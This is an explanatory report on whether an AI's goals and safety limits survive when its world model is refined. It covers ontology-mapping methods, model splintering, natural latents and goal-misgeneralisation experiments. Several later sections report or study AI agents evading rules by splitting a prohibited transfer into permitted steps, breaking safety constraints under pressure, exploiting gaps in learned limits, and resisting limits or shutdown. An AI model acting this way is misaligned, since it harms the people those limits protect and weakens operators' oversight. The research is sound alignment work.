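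### Fitting maps in both directions

De Blanc's method works on models with finitely many hidden states. The transitions work as in an MDP, but the agent sees only a sensor reading that depends on the state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities, with one column for each starting state. A matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have the same actions and readings but no states in common.

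To translate a goal, de Blanc looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. A new state's value is then the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. A pullback is the special case in which φ gives all the probability to one old state. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if the structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

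The method fits φ together with a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. It chooses the pair that minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms with A, which the matrix sizes rule out, so the version here follows the paper's verbal explanation.) The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ predicts the result of action x in the new model by mapping the new state to old states, taking the action there and mapping the result back. D measures how far these predictions are from the model's own by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the columns. When the model's own prediction is certain, the divergence is −ln p, where p is the probability the product gives to the same outcome. The two sums over actions therefore favor maps that let each model simulate the other,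 as in an approximate, two-way version of bisimulation.

### The corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

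A simple hill-climbing program, started from random values, found several local optima, and de Blanc published the best result of ten runs. Each column below shows how φ distributes one new cell over the old ones.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
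| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fit can't be perfect. An agent that moves left from new cell 5, the right end of the new corridor, reaches new cell 4. The detour first translates new cell 5 into old cell 4, and a move left from there leads to old cell 3. The published φ⁻¹ then sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability only 0.715, and most of the remaining probability goes to new cell 3. This one prediction adds −ln 0.715 ≈ 0.34 to the total divergence.

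The goal still translates. The right end had a value of 1 and every other cell 0, so the values of the new cells are the bottom row of the table, and the agent should stand in new cell 5. De Blanc notes that this agrees with intuition. A goal or a ban that concerns an end of the corridor is easy to translate because the sensor identifies each end directly.

### A ban on the second cell

De Blanc's paper considers only goals. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's matrix to translate a limit. Suppose the operator has banned old cell 2 because its floor has a hole. The ban is a cost of 1 in old cell 2 and 0 elsewhere, so φ translates it into the second row of the table (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0).

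The old ban either applied to a cell or did not, but the new one has a value of about one half at cell 3. That value comes from a fit to movements and readings, neither of which involved the hole, so it is not the probability of a hole in new cell 3. Old cell 2 was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, those two descriptions fit different cells, and the matrix divides its weight between the descriptions.

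| Translation of the ban | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published φ | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror image of φ | 0 | 1 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| Where φ⁻¹ sends old cell 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| "One step from the left end" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Two steps from the right end" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring a strict ban requires choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, an agent at the right end may walk two cells to the left, and with a threshold of 0.5 it may walk only one. If the hole is two steps from the right end, the agent can fall into it under the higher threshold.

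Neither model changes if we reverse the order of the cells in both corridors and swap left and right. The mirror image of de Blanc's solution therefore has exactly the same divergence, but it gives new cell 3 a weight of 0.496 for old cell 2. As a result, even the seemingly neutral threshold of ½ bans cell 3 under one map and permits it under the other, and the random starting values determine which map the program finds.

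A designer might instead treat the ban as a cost with a budget of zero, which forbids every cell with a positive weight. Here that rule bans cells 2 and 3, which is safe wherever the hole is. But a fitted map can give tiny positive weights to many states, and the rule would ban all of them. For example, the reverse map sends old cell 2 to new cell 1 with probability 0.014, so a zero budget based on that map would ban the left end too. A positive budget also makes little sense, because it would treat two steps in cell 3 as about as bad as one step in cell 2, even though a cell either has a hole or doesn't.

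### Two rooms that look the same

The old cells in the corridor at least behave differently from one another. Suppose that moving right from the last cell takes the agent into room A or room B with equal probability. Both rooms give the same sensor reading, and any move from either leads back to the corridor. The operator bans room B because someone is asleep there.

If we swap the names A and B throughout the old model, every transition probability and every reading stays the same. So for any pair of maps there is a second pair, with A and B exchanged, that has the same divergence. If the new model also has two such rooms, one pair puts the ban on the sleeper's room and the other on the empty one. De Blanc's first requirement, that state names should be irrelevant, guarantees this result, so more data or a better search can't change it.

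At first the mistake makes no difference to the agent's behaviour. It can't choose a room, so it enters each equally often, and the only way to respect a ban on either room is to stay in the corridor. But if the agent later gets a sensor that tells the doors apart and a way to choose between them, an agent with the wrong map will avoid the empty room and wake the sleeper. (De Blanc lists replaced sensors and motors among the problems that the method leaves open, along with continuous models and efficient search in large ones.)

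The remedy for bisimulation was to require matching costs. This works here only if both models already have costs to match. The new model has none until someone decides which of its states are banned, which the map was supposed to determine.

### Detecting that a concept has split

Some later work focuses more on detecting when a translation is ambiguous than on computing one. In episode 18 (2022) of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Stuart Armstrong defines model splintering as what happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal or reward function break down, as when the ether disappeared from physics. *Reward splintering for AI design* explains why this is common. Most labels, such as "happiness" or "human being", describe collections of features that usually occur together, and a label applies less well when some of those features occur without the others.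 Being one step from the left end and being two steps from the right end were features that occurred together in this way.

*Model splintering formalism* defines the idea formally. A model consists of features, a set E of environments (combinations of feature values) and a probability distribution Q. A new model refines an old one if a map q takes some of the new environments onto all of the old ones and the new model's probabilities, carried over by q, are at least as good as the old model's. This is broader than refinement of a state abstraction, because q may leave out some new environments. A refactoring of a reward function R is a reward function on the new model that equals R(q(e)) for every environment e where q is defined. The new model splinters R if there is no unique natural refactoring.

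To apply this to the ban, we can treat cells as environments and let q send new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 to old cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. Any refactoring must then ban cell 2 and permit cells 1, 4 and 5, but it may ban or permit cell 3. Two rules that meet these conditions are "ban the cell next to the left end" and "ban the inner cells that aren't next to the right end". If both count as natural, the ban has splintered. The agent then knows that its instructions don't cover cell 3, whereas de Blanc's method gives it the number 0.503. The agent can avoid the cell or ask the operator. *Reward splintering for AI design* likewise proposes that an AI use human feedback as needed.

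Whoever applies the definitions must choose q and judge which refactorings are natural, and both steps are difficult. Because the definitions take q as given, the ban in the case of the two rooms goes wherever q puts it, and nothing in the definitions marks the case as ambiguous. They describe what makes a refactoring natural only as "some naturalness or simplicity properties", so someone who finds the rule about the left end much simpler than its rival would conclude that the ban hasn't splintered. Armstrong's slides list weaknesses of the formalism, including that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand".

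### Keeping the same facts, or the same values

A second line of work is about what a correct translation would be. MIRI published a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. A version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has separate parts on realistic world-models and value specification. The ontology identification problem, which involves both topics, is how to make an agent keep pursuing the same outcomes in the outside world while its representation of that world changes.

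Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of diamonds. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics define diamond in terms of carbon atoms, and their AI learns atomic physics during its development. If it later discovers nuclear physics, carbon atoms are no longer basic objects in its model of the world. Freezing the ontology would keep the definition intact but could leave the AI unable to describe the world correctly. *Ontology identification* imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that can only consider simulations of classical physics as people understood it around 1900. None of these hypotheses is correct, because the actual universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical.

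By this standard, the ban on old cell 2 should still apply to the hole, which is the right answer in the corridor. In the two rooms, the ban should still protect the sleeper. But the standard sets a requirement for a solution without giving a method for meeting it. The agent needs evidence that links the banned state to a place in the world, such as the operator pointing at the hole, and neither de Blanc's matrices nor q contains any.

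In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y should by default have the value that X had. His example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Its members could conclude that there is no real heat and that nothing warm ever had value. Yudkowsky argues that they should value disordered kinetic energy instead, so that a warm summer remains better than a cold winter. He presents this as a claim about what one ought to do. An agent that stopped valuing heat altogether would be equally consistent.

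The rule clearly resolves de Blanc's first example, because temperature is still a property of large systems in quantum physics, so a limit of 22 °C can apply to it. The rule also agrees with the pullback when new states are parts of old ones. In the corridor, however, old cell 2 doesn't consist of new cells, because the old model was wrong about how many cells there were.

Yudkowsky discusses harder cases of this kind. People who had grouped the heat of chilli peppers with the heat of a fire might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or change their minds about one of them. If they had come to believe that the valuable thing was caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was made of, they could look for whatever most resembles it, or they could go back to the feeling that existed before the theory and attach that to the new physics. Yudkowsky calls the second option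 "rewind and rescue" and finds it more appealing when a theory of value rests on a factual mistake.

For the ban, rewinding means asking why the operator chose old cell 2. The ban belongs to new cell 2 if a worker measured one step from the left-hand door to the hole, and to new cell 3 if the worker counted two steps from the right-hand door. A cost function doesn't include this reason, so the right cell can't be determined from it. Dropping a limit is also more dangerous than dropping a value, because an agent that no longer values anything has no motive to act, while an agent that drops one limit keeps pursuing its goal without it.

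*On Goal-Models* suggests a richer kind of goal, which represents how someone wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how it is. The post describes the idea as still "fairly inchoate". A commenter argues that such a goal would help in an ontological crisis, because it could include how its parts relate to each other and why they matter. In the corridor, a record such as "hole, one step from the left-hand door" would be enough to find the cell, provided the new model contains "hole" and "door".

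### When the old concept must reappear

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts must be recoverable from any new model that meets certain conditions. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observables with a latent, an unobserved variable in its model. Alice's latent, Λ_A, and Bob's latent, Λ_B, may be completely different. When a limit is carried into a new model, Alice's model corresponds to the old one and Bob's to the new one.

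The theorem makes two assumptions about both agents:

- Agreement: their models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint probability distribution.
- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so the latent explains all the dependence between them.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Bob's latent, whichever latent he uses, if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy requires that Λ_A can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

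Redundancy is enough because it means Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of Bob's latent Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Λ_B allows only one value of Λ_A. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he may use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each observable must determine Λ_A.

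The function from Λ_B to Λ_A plays the same role as the merging map g, so any limit on Λ_A can be pulled back to the new model even if nobody designed that model as a refinement. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizeable chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. Any other model that makes the same predictions about two such chunks, and fully explains the dependence between them, must have a latent that approximately determines the temperature. A limit of 22 °C can therefore survive a switch to a physical model without atoms.

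The theorem can also preserve a limit on the tank. Suppose that each valve is permanently sound or permanently sticking, that one in ten sticks, and that the operator bans filling through sticking valves. Let X₁ be the overflow record of a valve's first 20 fillings and X₂ that of the next 20. Given the type of valve, the two records are independent. Any overflow shows that the valve sticks, and the probability that a sticking valve completes 20 fillings without an overflow is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. Either record therefore leaves less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the type. A new model might describe the plant in terms of pressure waves, with no reference to valves. If it predicts the same records and its latent explains the dependence between them, that latent determines the type of valve to within 0.0002 bits.

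Small errors in mediation and redundancy weaken the guarantee only gradually. In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each. Knowing one batch leaves at most about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. If a limit depends on a yes-or-no fact, 0.12 bits of uncertainty allows the best guess to be wrong in up to 6% of cases under the distribution the two models share. An agent that seeks out the ambiguous cases could be wrong far more often, just as the averages for the tank fail when the agent changes the mix of valves.

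### Where the guarantee doesn't apply

The ban on old cell 2 fails the agreement condition. The other two conditions are easier to meet. Suppose an agent moves at random and records its moves and sensor readings. A long enough record up to the present almost certainly includes a visit to an end wall, which is enough to determine the agent's current cell. The same is true of a long enough record from the present on. Given the current cell, the two records are independent. The agent's position is therefore an approximate natural latent in the old model. But walking from one end of the corridor to the other takes three steps in the old model and four in the new one, so the models disagree about the records that reveal the position.

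This will often happen, because people commonly adopt a new model to predict something better. Wentworth and Lorell require the models to agree only about X₁ and X₂. A scientist who wants a concept to outlast the current theory should therefore tie it to parts of the world that the theory already predicts correctly. An operator can do the same with a limit, but has to know in advance which predictions will stay the same under a better model.

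Agreement isn't always necessary, however. If the agent learns that sticking valves come in rusty and gritty kinds, its predictions about overflow records change, but the ban on sticking valves still translates because both kinds are sticking valves. The theorem describes when translation is certain for any new model. A designer who can inspect a particular new model may find a translation even without agreement.

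The two rooms fail the redundancy condition. Their sensor readings are identical, so no record of the readings shows whether the agent entered A or B, and a new model could predict every reading perfectly while representing only one room. The same is true of the original vase and its identical replacement if the agent observes nothing that distinguishes them.

Natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. With two observables, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. Even with a natural latent, the theorem shows only that a translating function exists. Alice and Bob still have to work out which of Bob's variables corresponds to which of Alice's.

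The theorem is separate from the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader conjecture that capable minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell support the hypothesis by noting that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that different networks seem to develop similar representations. They also suggest that a system with limited capacity might converge on natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between its observables.

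Critics of the hypothesis doubt that the pressure to predict well leads every capable mind to the same categories. Wentworth and Lorell start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions with radically different internal structures. Their theorem gives conditions under which that difference doesn't matter for a particular concept. It is an empirical question how many of the limits people care about meet those conditions, and some familiar ones seem unlikely to. For instance, whether a vase belongs to a neighbour may depend on a single receipt, rather than being revealed by two separate parts of the world.

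## Does the worry that goal limits dissolve follow from these results?

The informal worry is that an AI may keep to its limits while its abilities are modest but stop once it understands the world much better. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagines a company that uses games and simulations to train AI systems to let certain characters remove them from a game and to leave the landscape of Minecraft intact. The training seems to work in both cases. Then a system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". He predicts that its limits won't carry over along with its skills.

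His first reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training pushes any capable system towards them, but nothing comparable pushes it towards the aims its makers intended. His second is that limits on impact and a willingness to accept shutdown get in the way of almost any aim, so a capable system has an incentive to work around them.

Yudkowsky puts the first point differently in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Training corrects a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but leaves alone a goal that fits the designers' intentions only on the test cases, because that goal produces no such error. He expects a fast gain in ability to break, at about the same time, many of the properties that designers relied on.

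A more recent version of the worry concerns agents built on language models. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) starts from an agent that behaves well and has no hidden aims. The agent represents its goals imprecisely, so it has a practical reason to work out what they mean, and in doing so it considers situations its training never covered. It might conclude that being helpful just means following whatever text came earlier in its context, or that being harmless requires forcing people to be safe. The post also lists benign conclusions, such as that the agent's goal is to follow instructions.

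### Four claims inside the worry

These arguments run together several claims about what happens to a limit, and the formal results support them to different degrees.

| Claim | What goes wrong in the formal models | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The limit becomes undefined | No map g recovers the old states from the new ones | The new model replaces the old one instead of refining it |
| The limit stays defined but stops restricting | The pulled-back cost no longer tracks the harm | The limit records an average, or a quantity that depends on how many states there are |
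| The agent adopts a different extension of the limit | The old limit doesn't settle the status of the new states | The agent learned the limit from examples that cover only part of a fibre |
| The agent searches out the cases where the limit is weakest | A small average error hides large errors in some states | Those states also offer more reward |

*Ontology identification* gives an example of the first claim. Suppose the diamond-making agent can consider many kinds of physics, but its utility function gives 0 wherever it finds no carbon atoms among the basic objects. Once the evidence favours quantum physics, the agent disregards nearly every universe it believes in and chooses its actions for the few that still contain basic carbon. A cost function with the same default would not limit the agent, because a cost of 0 everywhere satisfies every budget. If the default were the highest possible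 cost, the agent could do nothing.

This can't happen under refinement, where g exists by definition. According to the same page, however, the problem may arise long before any new physics, as soon as an AI finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. If the new representation keeps all the old information, the designer only has to find the map back to the old states, which is a much milder problem than having no map to find.

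The second claim is true of only some limits, and a designer can usually tell which by inspecting the limit before refinement. The flat penalty for each filling of the tank and the penalty for lost reachability can both stop restricting the agent, but a conservative bound can do so only if the coarse model left out some behaviour.

### Sixty-four limits that fit the same training

For the third claim, suppose that a fibre has ten fine states, that training covered four of them, and that the agent learned to avoid all four. A yes-or-no limit may forbid or permit each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 limits fit the training equally well. The pullback, which forbids all ten, is one of them. The coarse model had no such ambiguity, because it treated all ten as a single forbidden state. If the agent later splits each of the ten states in two, and training had reached only one half of each of the original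 four, 16 states have no label and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 limits fit.

More experience of the world doesn't reduce this number by itself. As the agent acts, it sees where its actions lead and corrects its transition probabilities in the new states, but it can't learn from these observations which of those states the operator meant to forbid. This is Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and goals, applied to a single fibre. The contrast is weaker for a limit on an event that the agent can still recognise. If the operator limits overflows and the new model represents them, the agent can use better transition probabilities to find which of the six states lead to overflows. The count applies to limits that the agent learned from labelled examples or from rewards.

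The forum post on goal reasoning rejects the strong form of the counting argument, which holds that misalignment is likely just because there are so many possible goals. It rejects this form because training picks out particular goals, which makes the number of possible goals irrelevant. The post keeps a weaker form, in which one lists the plausible readings of a goal and judges whether the intended one is more likely than all the others together.

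A sensible learner that has found four members of the fibre forbidden will probably forbid most of the rest. If it gets each unlabelled state right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets all six right with probability 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, far better than one in 64. With 60 unlabelled states, the probability of getting them all right drops to about 0.05. Neural networks don't err independently, because they generalise by features that many states share, so they may get all 60 right or get a whole group wrong.

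### Why planning makes the gaps matter

Even a few errors in the learned limit can do harm, because the agent will take a wrongly permitted action whenever it yields more reward than the alternatives. If the limit wrongly forbids an action, the agent chooses another.

Suppose an agent has 100 plans, of which 20 should be forbidden, and its learned limit misses one of the 20. If the agent picked at random among the 81 plans its limit allows, it would choose the bad one about once in 81 tries. But if forbidden plans give a reward of 2 and the others give 1, a planner that maximizes reward chooses the bad one every time. In the tank, the averaged limit is too loose only for sticking valves, which give a reward of 3 per filling instead of 1.

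The argument depends on the extra reward. If a robot can't tell silk wallpaper from paint and earns the same in both kitchens, it has no reason to prefer the kitchen with silk, so it damages the silk only as often as its work happens to take it there. The fourth claim therefore holds when reward rises with the harm that the limit misses. This is probably common, since people seldom forbid things that nobody would gain from doing.

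*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes a related concern, the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an AI with long-term aims finds a harmful plan that is still compatible with the other things it cares about. Language-model agents already do something similar on a small scale. In several cases described in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out a prohibited transfer by splitting it into permitted actions, without being told to evade the rule. The gap was in the rule from the beginning, so these cases did not involve refinement.

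Soares also predicts that a capable system will resist the limit itself. A constrained MDP can't represent this, because the budget is part of the problem definition. The planner uses up the slack the budget leaves, but it has no action that changes the budget. A designer could add such actions, for example persuading the operator to raise the limit. The planner would then treat them like any others and avoid them only if they carried a penalty. The theory of abstraction therefore supports the claim that a planner exploits errors in a limit, but it gives no evidence on whether capable systems come to have motives to remove their limits.

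### A good model can compute the old limit

One reply to the worry is that an agent whose model is rich enough to plan with can also compute the pullback. This is true under refinement, and computing the pullback may be much simpler than the planning the agent already does.

But an agent may compute a limit without acting on it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent which performs well across a wide enough range of conditions must have learned the true causal dynamics of its environment. The theorem assumes a given utility function. Two agents may learn the same correct dynamics, do equally well in training, and pursue different goals elsewhere. The paper proves a similar result for agents trained on an evaluator's feedback, which may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of learning to be honest, even if every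 evaluation during training was correct. Computing the pullback also doesn't help if the old function was itself wrong, as with the flat cost of 0.04.

A designer can move the check on a limit outside the agent. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by a language model, which receives instructions about an obstacle near the start of a conversation that lasts hundreds of steps. Language models follow such instructions less reliably as the conversation grows, and the paper reports that a stronger model doesn't remove the problem. The system keeps the obstacle's position in a tool outside the conversation, and the tool checks each route before the arm moves. Like a shield, the tool keeps enforcing the limit when the controller's representation changes, as long as the tool can still identify the obstacle and the arm.

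### An agent that values its limit will protect it

A second reply is that an agent judges any change to itself by its present values, so if it cares about a limit, it has a reason to make sure its later self still respects that limit. Soares's own example gives this some support. He points out that people who understand evolution still don't want to rewire their brains to enjoy food only as a means to having descendants.

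However, people kept the tastes that evolution happened to give them, which were never the same as what natural selection favoured. An agent that protects its limit will likewise protect the limit it actually acquired. In the fibre of ten states, suppose it acquired a set of verdicts on the four states it has seen. All 64 ways of extending those verdicts to the other six states preserve them, so wanting to preserve them gives the agent no reason to choose the pullback. The reply is much stronger if the agent acquired a rule about the coarse state and still computes which coarse state it is in, because only one of the 64 extensions, the pullback, then keeps the rule.

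The forum post's author had hoped that an agent would stabilise its stated goals in this way while it was still less capable than people, but now thinks this is unlikely to happen by default. An agent that wants to fix its priorities permanently has a reason to check first that it has understood them correctly, and checking involves the same reasoning that might change them. In one long conversation, the author prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to think through its goals, and the model came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting them. A single session with leading questions is weak evidence, but it shows that a current model can come up with this idea.

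Limits that an agent has only been given as instructions seem less secure. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied language-model agents that could not both finish their task and respect a safety constraint. The agents tended to violate the constraint, and better reasoning sped up the decline in safety because the models constructed verbal justifications for the violation. This is evidence against the idea that more capable reasoning alone protects a limit. However, the agents' goals also conflicted directly with the constraint, and not every refinement involves such a conflict.

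### A better model may find the limit that people meant

The most optimistic reply is that refinement can improve a limit, as when a ban on filling from "half full" narrows to cases where the valve sticks. A model that predicts people well should also contain much information about what they meant by their instructions. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the view that alignment generalises further than capabilities, which is the opposite of Soares's thesis, and tries to reconcile the two partly through their different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

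Soares accepts that models will learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions. He argues that this isn't reassuring, because knowing what people want doesn't make a system want it. In this report's terms, the model may contain the information without the cost function using it.

In other cases, no further facts about the world would settle the question. *Ontology identification* asks whether a diamond-maker should count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the usual carbon-12 but forms the same chemical bonds. Someone who wrote "carbon" before anyone knew about neutrons never decided whether it included carbon-14. The pullback counts both kinds because people used to classify both simply as carbon, but this follows from the method and is not evidence of what the person would have wanted. The page compares this with a more serious question. People who have only met humans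 can apply the word "person" without trouble until they discover chimpanzees. They may then learn everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it.

Asking people to label the unlabelled states is the obvious remedy, and it may not take many labels. Each new label halves the number of compatible limits, from 64 to 32 and so on. An agent that asks before it enters an unlabelled state needs labels only for the states it plans to use, which may be one or two of the six. The agent must still notice when a state is new in a relevant way and keep identifying the right people to ask. *Ontology identification* points out that the second requirement can also fail, because the new model may represent the concept "programmer" differently too.

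### Which extension do trained agents adopt?

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal outside training, go back to 2022. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard example, in which an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, so both goals fitted the data, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level, which its trainers didn't intend.

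*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can produce a policy that pursues a substitute goal when too few training levels distinguish it from the true goal. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses at most α on average in training, so training that tolerates a shortfall of α or more may end with that policy. If such levels make up a share β of the levels the policy meets later, and it can lose more than C on each of them, its average loss there can exceed βC.

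In one of their tests, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, and about 1% in one where the cheese usually lies on a dish. Langosco and co-authors had found in 2022 that 2% was enough in a modified version of the coin game.

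Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This replaces an average error with a worst-case one, the distinction that determined how well a budget survives an approximate model. These methods did better in most settings. In the corner task, they all avoided the wrong goal when only 1% of the original levels distinguished it from the intended one. The strongest version did so at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it needed an exact solution of each level, which is rarely available. With estimated returns, one of the methods did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests task.

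The approach assumes that training can produce the levels that separate the goals and that the reward is reliable on those levels. It therefore can't cover a distinction that nobody can draw until the agent's model improves.

An agent can also create the misleading correlation through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and describe it in terms of state abstraction. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other end, earning 1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one. A trained agent takes a different path for each colour, so it can infer the signal from its location and stops using the signal itself. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a standard method that learns from the current policy's own runs. When they then added a patch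 of ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

The agent's abstraction satisfies a weaker form of bisimulation, which requires states to match only where the agent's current policy goes. If the operator had forbidden the wrong goal, the agent would still walk into it after a slip, even though the limit had not changed, because its representation no longer includes the fact that makes this goal the wrong one. DQN, which also learns from stored earlier runs, performed optimally with and without ice when it kept 100,000 past steps but did worse when it kept only 10,000. Random actions on 20% of steps protected PPO in this maze but not in a task where the agent had to remember whether it had collected a key. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies, from 2018 to 2024, that report evidence of policy confounding.

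These experiments show that agents sometimes adopt the wrong extension. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the choice follows a pattern. They trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a small maze. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and 96 went on to learn a second, with 3 million training steps per stage. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 runs.

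Training did not determine which of two objects an agent should choose, yet the preferences were mostly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value the other features of the second goal less. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

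So agents are more likely to learn some of the goals that fit their training than others, and a count like 64 overstates how unpredictable they are. But an agent's goal can be predictable and still not be the one the designer intended. An agent trained on red crosses will tend to pursue crosses of other colours, which is a mistake if the designer cared about red.

Language models may show similar regularities. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, using 66 values from developers' published targets. The model's internal activity while it applied a value predicted these effects significantly better than comparisons of the values' written descriptions did. So a designer can't rely on a limit's wording alone to predict how far its effects will spread.

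No published experiment appears to have tested what happens to a limit when an agent's world model is refined. The maze studies change the environment or the training, and they examine goals without a separate limit. The forum post's author reported in September 2025 having found no experiment on what prolonged reasoning about goals does to a language model's goals. The closest was a 2024 study of whether models of that time moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal it served.

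*The Missing Boundary* (2026) examines what happens to an agent's limits when its context is condensed to save space. Across 1,800 runs by autonomous agents in 16 kinds of ordinary work, the researchers keep the constraints in full, condense them faithfully or leave them out, to separate the effect of condensing from the effect of losing the limit. Condensing changes the agent's representation by discarding distinctions, whereas the worry is about an agent that gains them.
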